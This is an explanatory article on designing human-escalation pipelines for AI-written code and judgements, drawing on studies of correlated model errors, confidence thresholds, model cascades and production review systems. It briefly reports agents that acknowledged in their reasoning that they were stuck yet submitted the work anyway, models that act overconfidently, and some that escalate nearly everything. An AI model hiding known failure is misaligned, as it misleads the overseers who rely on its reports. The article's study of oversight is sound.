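| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
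| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for certain option letters. The excess over chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. GPT-4.1 got about half the questions wrong, so comparing its answers with Sonnet's would have missed around 40% of its errors. The test is very small, though, and some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key.

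A larger test from September 2026 found an even higher miss rate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. Two wrong judges always agree when there are only two responses to choose from, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would miss about 60% of the errors.

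Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. It stayed about the same after adjustment for how hard the pairs were for weaker models. Faulty labels could explain part of the result, because when a label is wrong, all the models that judged the pair correctly are marked wrong together. If 3 labels in 100 were wrong, they would account for a large part of an 8% error rate.

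Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This figure is harder to apply to an alarm based on disagreement between models, because some of the correlation may come from events that were hard for anyone to predict. If an error is the gap between forecast and outcome, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have errors with a correlation of 1.

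### Items that every model gets wrong

Adding another model helps only if it is right where the others are wrong. Suppose every model is wrong on the same 5% of items, and each independently fails on 10% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on 14.5% of items. Three such models are all wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with 0.3% if all their errors were independent, and adding more models cannot bring that 5.1% below 5%.

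*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in its pool failed the same 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics set MATH-500, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen shows that no statistical model can determine this rate from pairwise correlations alone, because pools with identical correlations can have different rates of total failure. A team that plans to use three or more models therefore has to count joint failures directly, on items with known answers.

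All 18 models failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems, or 7.9%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 18%. The best model failed on 11, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement between it and the other 17 would have missed at most 5 of its errors. The alarm might have missed fewer, because the models may have given different wrong answers to those 5 problems.

The format of the questions greatly affects how often all the models fail together. Chen gave models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, every model got the same 10 questions (12.7%) wrong. In a large pool, some model is likely to pick the right option by luck, and one correct answer is enough to trigger an alarm. Lucky guesses are rare in code, so results from multiple-choice tests can make a large panel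 look safer than it would be for programs.

### Programs by people and by coding agents

Software engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks 15 geometric conditions on a set of radar points and produces 241 true-or-false values. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were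 independent, and later work traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment in June 2026 with the original specification. Five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs.

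Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and the average was 387 failures per million. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even the expected number was high because one program failed on 10,469 inputs and so was bound to overlap with others by chance. The 17 Rust programs had 419 joint failures, compared with 5 expected under independence.

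Ron and colleagues also report how many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Their counts imply that 16 of the 21 faulty programs formed one group that failed on the same 419 inputs. In most of the matching pairs, the two programs came from different agents and were written in different languages.

The main cause was that many programs computed the wrong circle when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the 15 conditions require. They used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius were 6, such a program would wrongly report that the points don't fit.

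Two other conditions were ambiguous. They compare an angle with a limit, and a programmer can use either the inside or the outside angle. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison that rounds numbers, so they can give different results when the angle is very close to the limit. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different angle from the reference program.

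One specification can't show how common such errors are in other software. In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 competition problems in five languages. They dropped programs that failed three basic tests. In about two-thirds of the remaining pairs, failures coincided significantly more often than expected by chance, and the overlap was larger on edge cases such as maximum-size inputs.

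Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have brought, and votes among five achieved 44%. With five programs, average reliability rose only from 88% to 91%. Even the most reliable pairing of models, at 97%, was less reliable than its stronger member alone, at 98%.

This baseline treats all tests of the same kind as equally difficult, so some of the measured dependence comes from tests that are hard for any program rather than from models sharing a particular misunderstanding.

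### A majority for a vote, one dissenter for an alarm

Voting still helped in the repeated interceptor experiment. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the majority output failed on 131 inputs per million on average, compared with 387 for single programs. The majority output never failed in 68% of the groups.

A vote among three programs produces the right output only if at least two of them are right, while one program that differs is enough to raise an alarm that something is wrong. In 4,400 of the groups of three, at least two members come from the group of 16 faulty programs, so the vote fails on all 419 inputs. But in 3,240 of those 4,400 groups, the third member never failed, so comparing the three outputs would have raised an alarm on every one of those inputs.

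When two programs disagree, there is no majority, but the disagreement can still raise an alarm. If a team compared one of the 16 with a program drawn at random from the other 47, the second program would be free of failures 57% of the time and would then expose every fault in the first. In 32% of cases, it would be another of the 16, and the fault would probably go unnoticed.

Programs can also fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, which can make a vote fail but still triggers an alarm. The same underlying mistake can also produce different failures in different programs. On one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 34 partly correct programs that failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used totals such as the size of a grid and not the arrangement of its values. They conclude that the diversity was largely an illusion. It is still useful for an alarm, because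 programs that fail on different tests disagree on at least one of them.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better reliability won't come from consensus. Still, on all but 5 questions, at least one model was right, so a system that used Gemini's answers and escalated whenever any other model differed would have flagged at least 24 of Gemini's 29 errors. It would also have flagged 181 of Gemini's correct answers, sending about two-thirds of all questions to a person.

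For code, a disagreement trigger also needs a test input on which the programs differ. The 16 programs failed on 419 inputs in a million, so 20 random inputs would have less than a 1% chance of including one of those failures, and a 95% chance would require about 7,000. A targeted search for differences between two programs could need far fewer inputs, but the experiment didn't test that approach.

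### What reduces shared errors

Nogueira and colleagues compared how votes among three programs performed when the programs had something in common and when they did not. For each case, the table shows the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs made errors independently.

| What varies | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
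| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and did so for all twelve models. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. On their main dataset, Hossain and colleagues similarly found that errors were as correlated between two prompt styles as within one. So asking one model to review a patch under several personas is probably a poor substitute for using a second model.

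The choice of second model matters more than simply having one. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures. Votes that combined them achieved 59% of the gain expected if failures were independent with three programs, and 69% with five. In the interceptor experiment, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so comparison with any of them would have exposed the faults in other models' programs. That experiment covered only one specification, which is too little evidence for preferring Codex in general.

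The studies disagree about whether stronger models share more errors. They did on multiple-choice questions and among Hossain and colleagues' judges, but in Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the stronger models had more distinctive failures. Simple faults shared by the weaker models may partly explain this. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models wrote none. The study left out the largest models available at the time, and it measured whether models failed the same tests, not whether they gave the same wrong answers.

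Pairing a strong model with a weak one lowers the correlation between their errors but sends more verdicts to human review. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. If a judge is right on 92 of 100 verdicts, the study's averages imply that a second judge of the same strength would disagree with about 6 of them, including 3 of the 8 errors. A small open judge, right 66% of the time, would disagree with about 35, including 4 or 5 of the errors. The weaker judge catches slightly more errors but requires more than five times as many reviews, because most of its disagreements are its own mistakes.

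Clearer specifications should reduce shared errors that come from ambiguity, such as the two angle conditions. Ravuri and Amarasinghe's tests support this, since adding clarifying sentences fixed GPT-4o's four confident errors, although the researchers already knew which problems to clarify. The circle mistake happened because the geometry was hard, even though the specification was clear. A warning or an extra worked example might have prevented it, but someone would first have had to notice the difficulty. Ron and colleagues did not rerun the agents with a revised specification.

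A team can test its own pair of models on past proposals with known outcomes by counting how many of the first model's faulty proposals the second model fails to contradict. Only faulty proposals count, so the sample has to be fairly large. With 100 faulty proposals and a true miss rate of 36%, the measured rate would usually fall between about 27% and 45%.

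## Experiments on the complete decision to act or escalate

Routing can fail even when the signal ranks proposals well. The two-grade signal in the running example makes no difference if the threshold is below 60% or above 89%. Routing also fails if the reviewer is no better at judging the escalated proposals than the model that wrote them. Most experiments on uncertainty test only the signal, but some test the whole decision to act or escalate.

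### How sure a model must be before it acts

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved that 1 − c_l ÷ c_w is the best threshold for calibrated confidence, also measured the thresholds that models use when nobody sets one. They tested eight models on records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. Each trial had two turns:

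1. The model read the case and a hint from a decision tree, a simple statistical model. One hint stated that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then gave a prediction and a one-sentence reason.
2. The model saw its own prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a person.

The hint gives every model a rough estimate of how reliable its prediction is, so differences in escalation should mostly reflect the level of confidence each model requires to act, rather than differences in confidence itself. For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rate against accuracy. They call the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows the costs for which each threshold would be right, calculated by applying the threshold formula in reverse.

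| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if all of them were right. In the running example, where one error is as bad as ten reviews, GPT-5-nano's threshold would be about right, while GPT-5-mini would act on predictions that are nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Several models' escalation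 rates also went up and down as accuracy increased, so a single threshold is only a rough summary.

The models' estimates of their own accuracy didn't predict their thresholds either. To infer these estimates, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju repeated the trials without the hint. If a model escalated the same share of cases without a hint as it did with a hint that its accuracy was 85%, they took its self-estimate to be 85%. Self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but escalated most of its predictions.

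This makes sense because a threshold should depend on costs rather than accuracy. The basic trials specified no costs, so each model's threshold presumably came from its training.

Self-estimates can also be accurate on average but far off for particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low for some groups of loan cases and 27 points too high for some groups of toxic comments.

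### Teaching a model the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% accuracy the best threshold for acting. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when accuracy on that kind of case was below 75% and acted when it was above. They also tried having the models reason more before answering.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
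|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor stated costs helped Qwen much on their own. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini benefited from stated costs alone, perhaps because users can't switch its reasoning off completely.

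Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. With an accuracy of 80% and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the model should act. The trained model made the right decision in 100% of cases across six cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. When the prompt gave the costs in dollars, the score on hotel bookings fell to 98.3%.

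Without the hint, the trained model was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% figure overstates the model's ability, because at extreme cost ratios almost any estimate leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any estimate in that range leads the model to escalate. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

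So a model can learn to calculate when to escalate while its estimate stays weak, and a perfect calculation can't correct a weak estimate. A pipeline can do the calculation in one line of code. In this experiment, a decision tree built from thousands of past cases supplied the estimate, but nothing comparable exists for a new patch. When Kaddour and colleagues had agents judge finished patches, the agents' estimates ranked good patches above bad ones little better than chance.

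### A threshold in the model or in the pipeline

A team can let the model decide when to escalate, or it can collect the model's confidence and apply a threshold itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. Models earned one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and lost between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ points, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

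The models answered almost every question regardless of the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169.

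All ten scores were still negative, though, and a system that never answered would have scored zero. Moving the threshold into the pipeline fixed the decision rule but did not correct the overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50.

Models use some internal confidence when they are allowed to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and warned it that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. It abstained on 57% of them, more often when the probability it assigned to its chosen answer was low. Yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer.

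A pipeline could probably have done better by withholding the same share of answers but choosing those with the lowest token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for this signal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found lower values, from 0.62 to 0.80, for four models including GPT-4o. Under the bell-curve assumption used for other signals, the full range of these AUROCs corresponds to an accuracy of 73% to 94% among the answers kept.

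Writing the threshold into the prompt isn't reliable either. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given percentage. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of 20 paraphrases made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions. A team that keeps its threshold in a prompt therefore has to retest the exact wording with each new model.

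Self-reported confidence may also be tied to the model's own decision. In Kumaran's experiment, a model answered a question, rated its confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know." In the four models without extended reasoning, numerical ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, with a median AUROC gap of 0.20, compared with about 0.02 for token probabilities. So if an agent reports 95% confidence and decides to go ahead, the pipeline shouldn't treat these as two independent signs that the proposal is good.

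For finished proposals, the evidence favours an escalation threshold in the pipeline. A team can set it from its own costs, test it on past outcomes and adjust it without changing the model.

### Passing doubtful items to a stronger model first

A pipeline can also chain several thresholds, so that a cheap model handles the easy items, a stronger model gets the doubtful ones, and a person sees only what remains. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses such a chain to judge which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges first, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. If none is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a pipeline would ask a person.

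To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues show a judge model five examples of one person's past preferences and record the probability it gives to each verdict. They repeat this for five people and average the results, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. On one set of chatbot answers, this method raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.10.

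The system guarantees that

probability that a verdict matches the human majority, given that the system gives one ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate. The guarantee itself holds with a chosen probability, here 90%. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on 500 labelled examples, testing from strict to lenient as in Learn then Test. They then repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows the results for summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement.

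| Method | Share of items judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, when its confidence is at least 90% | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4-turbo, with the most lenient threshold that met the target on the labelled examples | 58% | 48% |
| Chain with the guarantee | 56% | 91% |

The last two methods judged almost the same share of items, but the one without a statistical test missed the target about half the time.

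The chain can also save money. On chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, a version with one simulated person judged 78% of the items for about a fifth of the cost of having GPT-4-turbo judge them all. But with five simulated people and a target of 85%, the chain cost nearly three times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo pass. The guarantee also held in over 90% of splits when the calibration and test texts came from different chatbots, which is a milder change than moving to a new codebase.

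The items left for people were also harder for them to judge. On chatbot conversations, an average of 82% of human judges agreed with the majority on these items, compared with 90% on the items that the chain judged. If the same is true of code, reviewers will be less reliable on escalated proposals than on ordinary ones, and a team that measures its reviewers on a random sample will overestimate how many faults they catch in escalated proposals. The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so a fault that most reviewers would miss doesn't count as an error.

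*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a chain that includes the person and uses their answers to adjust the thresholds. With two small Llama models, the chain had a lower combined cost of errors, computation and escalation than either model alone on three of four sets of multiple-choice questions. The benefit was unclear on the fourth, a set of medical exam questions, probably because the confidence estimates were poor. The system gets feedback only on items it escalates, so it can't learn from the errors it accepts.

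A chain of models helps only if the next model is better at the items it receives. Ding found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed more often than GPT-4.1 mini's without being more accurate. Ding also simulated routing within the GPT-4.1 family, sending questions to a more expensive model when a cheaper model's samples disagreed.

| Routing | Accuracy of majority answers |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1 nano | 30% |
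| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Random routing | 30–34% |
| Routing by agreement | 30–36% |
| Perfect routing | 44% |

Routing by agreement slightly beat random routing but did worse than always using the mid-sized model, because it sent the hard questions to a model that was no better at them. Even perfect routing would have gained only four points. Ding labels these as results on GPQA, but they are closer to the average of the study's GPQA and AIME scores. A newer, stronger model at the end of the chain could change the result, so a team should first check how well each model does on the items on which the others are uncertain.

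A middle model can also increase the total time by clearing faulty proposals. In the running example, the signal flags 300 proposals, including 120 faults, and the total is 550 hours if people review them all. Suppose a stronger model checks these 300 first and clears 90% of the correct ones but also 25% of the faulty ones. People then review only 108 proposals, which takes 54 hours, but 110 faults escape instead of 80, and the total rises to 604 hours. To save time overall, the stronger model would have to catch more than 85% of the 120 faults.

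### Asking a question instead of handing over the task

Even a stronger model can't resolve doubt about details missing from a request. If an engineer asks for a new limit on login attempts without giving the number, any model has to guess, but a short question would settle it without a full review. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) therefore has an agent report two figures at every step. Action confidence is how likely its next action is to help, and request uncertainty is how much the request leaves open. The agent has to ask for clarification if request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

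Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated online shopping and household chores. Half the requests lacked a detail, such as the colour of a shirt or where to put a mug. An agent that asked about a vague request received the full version and carried on. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that concerned vague requests) with recall (the share of vague requests that the agent asked about):

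F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On household chores, average F1 was 0.68 when agents reported two confidence figures, 0.39 when they reported only one, and 0.50 when they reported one and kept a record of their past confidence. Reporting two figures improved F1 by 73% over one figure alone and by 36% over one figure with a record. On shopping, the averages were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21, in the same order.

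However, F1 makes the method look better than it is. Half the requests were vague, so an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The two-figure agents barely beat that F1 on chores and fell well short of it on shopping. Accuracy shows a clearer benefit on chores, where the agents correctly decided whether to ask 68% of the time, compared with 50% for always asking. On shopping they were right 49% of the time, and GPT-5.1 asked about one vague request in ten.

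The extra reporting may also distract agents from the task. Across all the tests, including ordinary tasks with no missing details, average success was 28.6% with one figure and 27.0% with two. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was clear and gave little thought to the action itself.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested the same ability on code changes. They took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and introduced three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements. Most gaps become apparent only once the agent starts working. The agent could ask questions of a language model that simulated a person and gave the missing information if the question targeted a gap. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed the tests.

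| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The number of solved tasks falls partly because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. With about four gaps per task, an agent that finds each one 35% of the time would find them all in about 2% of attempts. The share of gaps found is the more useful measure, and no model reached 40%.

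In 45% of the Claude failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. A pipeline that checked the reasoning could have escalated those attempts.

Training can help agents decide when to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about code changes, and training on code changes improved its questions about database queries, though each test used only 30 tasks.

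HiL-Bench is the only one of these experiments that involves changes to a codebase, and it tests how agents ask questions during the work, not whether they accept or escalate a finished patch. The others used loans, exam questions, pairs of texts, shopping and chores. More work on software is under way, including *Asking What Matters* (2026), on training agents to ask useful questions, and two October papers on unclear or incomplete requirements, *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) and *SWE-Clar* (2026).

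## Records from systems in use

A log from a working system covers far more items than an experiment does, and the items are real. But unlike an experiment, which starts from items with known answers, a log records only what people did with each item, such as accepting it or undoing it later. How much we can learn from a log about a confidence signal depends on how closely those actions follow correctness.

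### What developers accept

JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, logs what developers do with the completions its editors suggest as they type. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) analysed 24,767,961 of these completions from the first half of 2025. All of them came from Mellum-4b, a 4-billion-parameter model. The confidence signal was the average token probability. Developers accepted 26% of the completions.

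Koohestani and colleagues tried to turn the signal into a probability of acceptance. They first used Platt scaling to fit one curve to about 20,000 separate coding examples. Then they used a curve for each developer, or for each developer on each project, and updated it as new decisions came in. As before, a Brier skill score below 0 means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

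| Signal | ECE | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.301 | −0.558 |
| One curve for everyone | 0.092 | −0.015 |
| One curve per developer | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| One curve per developer and project | 0.068 | 0.013 |

The shared curve removed two-thirds of the calibration error, but its predictions were slightly worse than predicting 26% every time. Using a separate curve for each programming language gave slightly better results for Python and slightly worse results for Java and Kotlin.

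Personal curves reduced the squared error by only about 2%, and the gain depended on how much data a developer supplied. The skill score was 0.024 for the most active developers and 0.009 for the least active. For developers with little activity on a given project, a project-specific curve scored −0.040. Scores also varied widely between developers (standard deviation 0.107), so personal calibration probably did no better than the average rate for many of them.

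The shared curve may have failed partly because it was trained on how closely completions matched the original code, while the log recorded whether they were accepted. That mismatch can't explain the small gain from personal curves, which were trained on acceptance.

Acceptance is a poor measure of correctness. Koohestani and colleagues note that a developer may discard a correct completion after thinking of a better approach, or accept a wrong one and fix it later. In the login example, a developer in a hurry might accept the faulty "<=", which the log would count as a success. Another might delete the correct "<" because the check belongs in a different file, which would count as a failure. A signal trained on these records learns to predict which code developers accept, including code that only looks right. The poor scores therefore don't prove that token probabilities are a poor guide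 to correctness, and good scores wouldn't have proved that they are a reliable one.

### When Claude Code stops and when people stop it

Logs of coding agents also record when an agent asks for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

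Users who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, a turn being the work the agent does before it next stops. More experienced users interrupted about 9%. They were also more likely to let the agent run without approving each action. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users did it in over 40%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

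Claude sorted samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
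| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops have little to do with doubt about a proposal. For example, an agent without a password has to ask for it even when its confidence in its plan is high.

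A high question rate also doesn't show that an agent asks at the right moments. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are vague. An agent that asks about those 20 and an agent that asks about 20 at random have the same question rate, but the second would find only about 4 of the vague requests. Asking more on complex tasks is a slightly better sign, though an agent could do that and still ask at the wrong points within each task. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong times or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. In HiL-Bench, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions targeted a real gap.

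The interruptions give a rough estimate of how often the agent should have asked a question. If users interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, and 32% of those interruptions supplied context or corrections, users stepped in for this reason on about 2% to 3% of turns. The rate of missed questions is probably higher, because users have to be watching to notice one.

### Filters that hide doubtful comments

Several companies use confidence thresholds in code review, mostly to decide which of an AI reviewer's comments engineers see. At Uber, one model writes comments on a code change and a second scores each comment (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025, *uReview*). An older system at Google answers human reviewers' comments with suggested edits (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023, *Resolving code review comments with ML*). Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, trained a model to predict whether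 a developer will act on a comment.

| System | Signal | Threshold | Volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's uReview (August 2025) | Second model's score for the comment | Separate for each assistant, language and type of comment | Over 90% of about 65,000 changes a week | 75% of comments rated useful; 65% addressed |
| Google's suggested edits (May 2023, history) | Model's confidence in the edit | Set so that half of the suggested edits are correct | Edits for about half of relevant comments | Authors applied 40–50% of the edits they previewed |
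| Atlassian's comment filter | Predicted chance that a developer acts on the comment | Chosen through A/B tests | Over 53,000 comments for training | About 40% of comments resolved, then 33% after expansion |

The Uber post also gives 65,000 as a monthly figure, so uReview's volume is uncertain. uReview counts a comment as addressed if five more runs on the final code produce no similar comment. This check works on every change, whereas the 75% figure comes only from engineers who chose to rate comments.

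Google's outcome is weaker than it sounds because code authors previewed only about 40% of the suggested edits. They therefore applied an edit for about 9% of relevant comments (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.45). This is consistent with the 7.5% of all reviewer comments reported in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024). The log contains no judgement on the edits that nobody previewed. DX's *Reducing Code Review Time at Google* reports that a later version raised the required precision to 70%.

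Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that suggests which code change caused an incident. The system found the cause 42% of the time, and Meta used confidence measures to detect weak answers and keep them from misleading engineers.

These filters hide items that the system is unsure about, whereas an escalation rule shows those items to a person. Companies set the filters strictly because poor comments make engineers ignore the tool. OpenAI likewise chose to let its internal code reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms.

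A team therefore shouldn't use the same threshold for posting comments and for escalating changes. Suppose an AI reviewer finds a possible bug and has a 40% chance of being right. The comment may not be worth posting if an engineer will read the change anyway, but if nobody else will read it, the change is worth escalating, because 40% is four times the chance of a fault at which a review becomes worthwhile in the running example (10%).

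### Changes merged without a human reader

Meta's RADAR is closer to the pipeline in the running example, because changes that pass its checks can take effect without human review. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

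Most of that difference could come from selection, since RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. Changes get a risk score before a language model reads any code, and in an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% contain 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The incident rate in that group would then be 13.5 times the rate among the rest. The comparison shows that RADAR picks safer changes, but not whether human review would have made them safer.

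Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. The paper gives only one revert rate and one incident rate for the whole period, so a reader can't tell how many extra faults the looser threshold let through.

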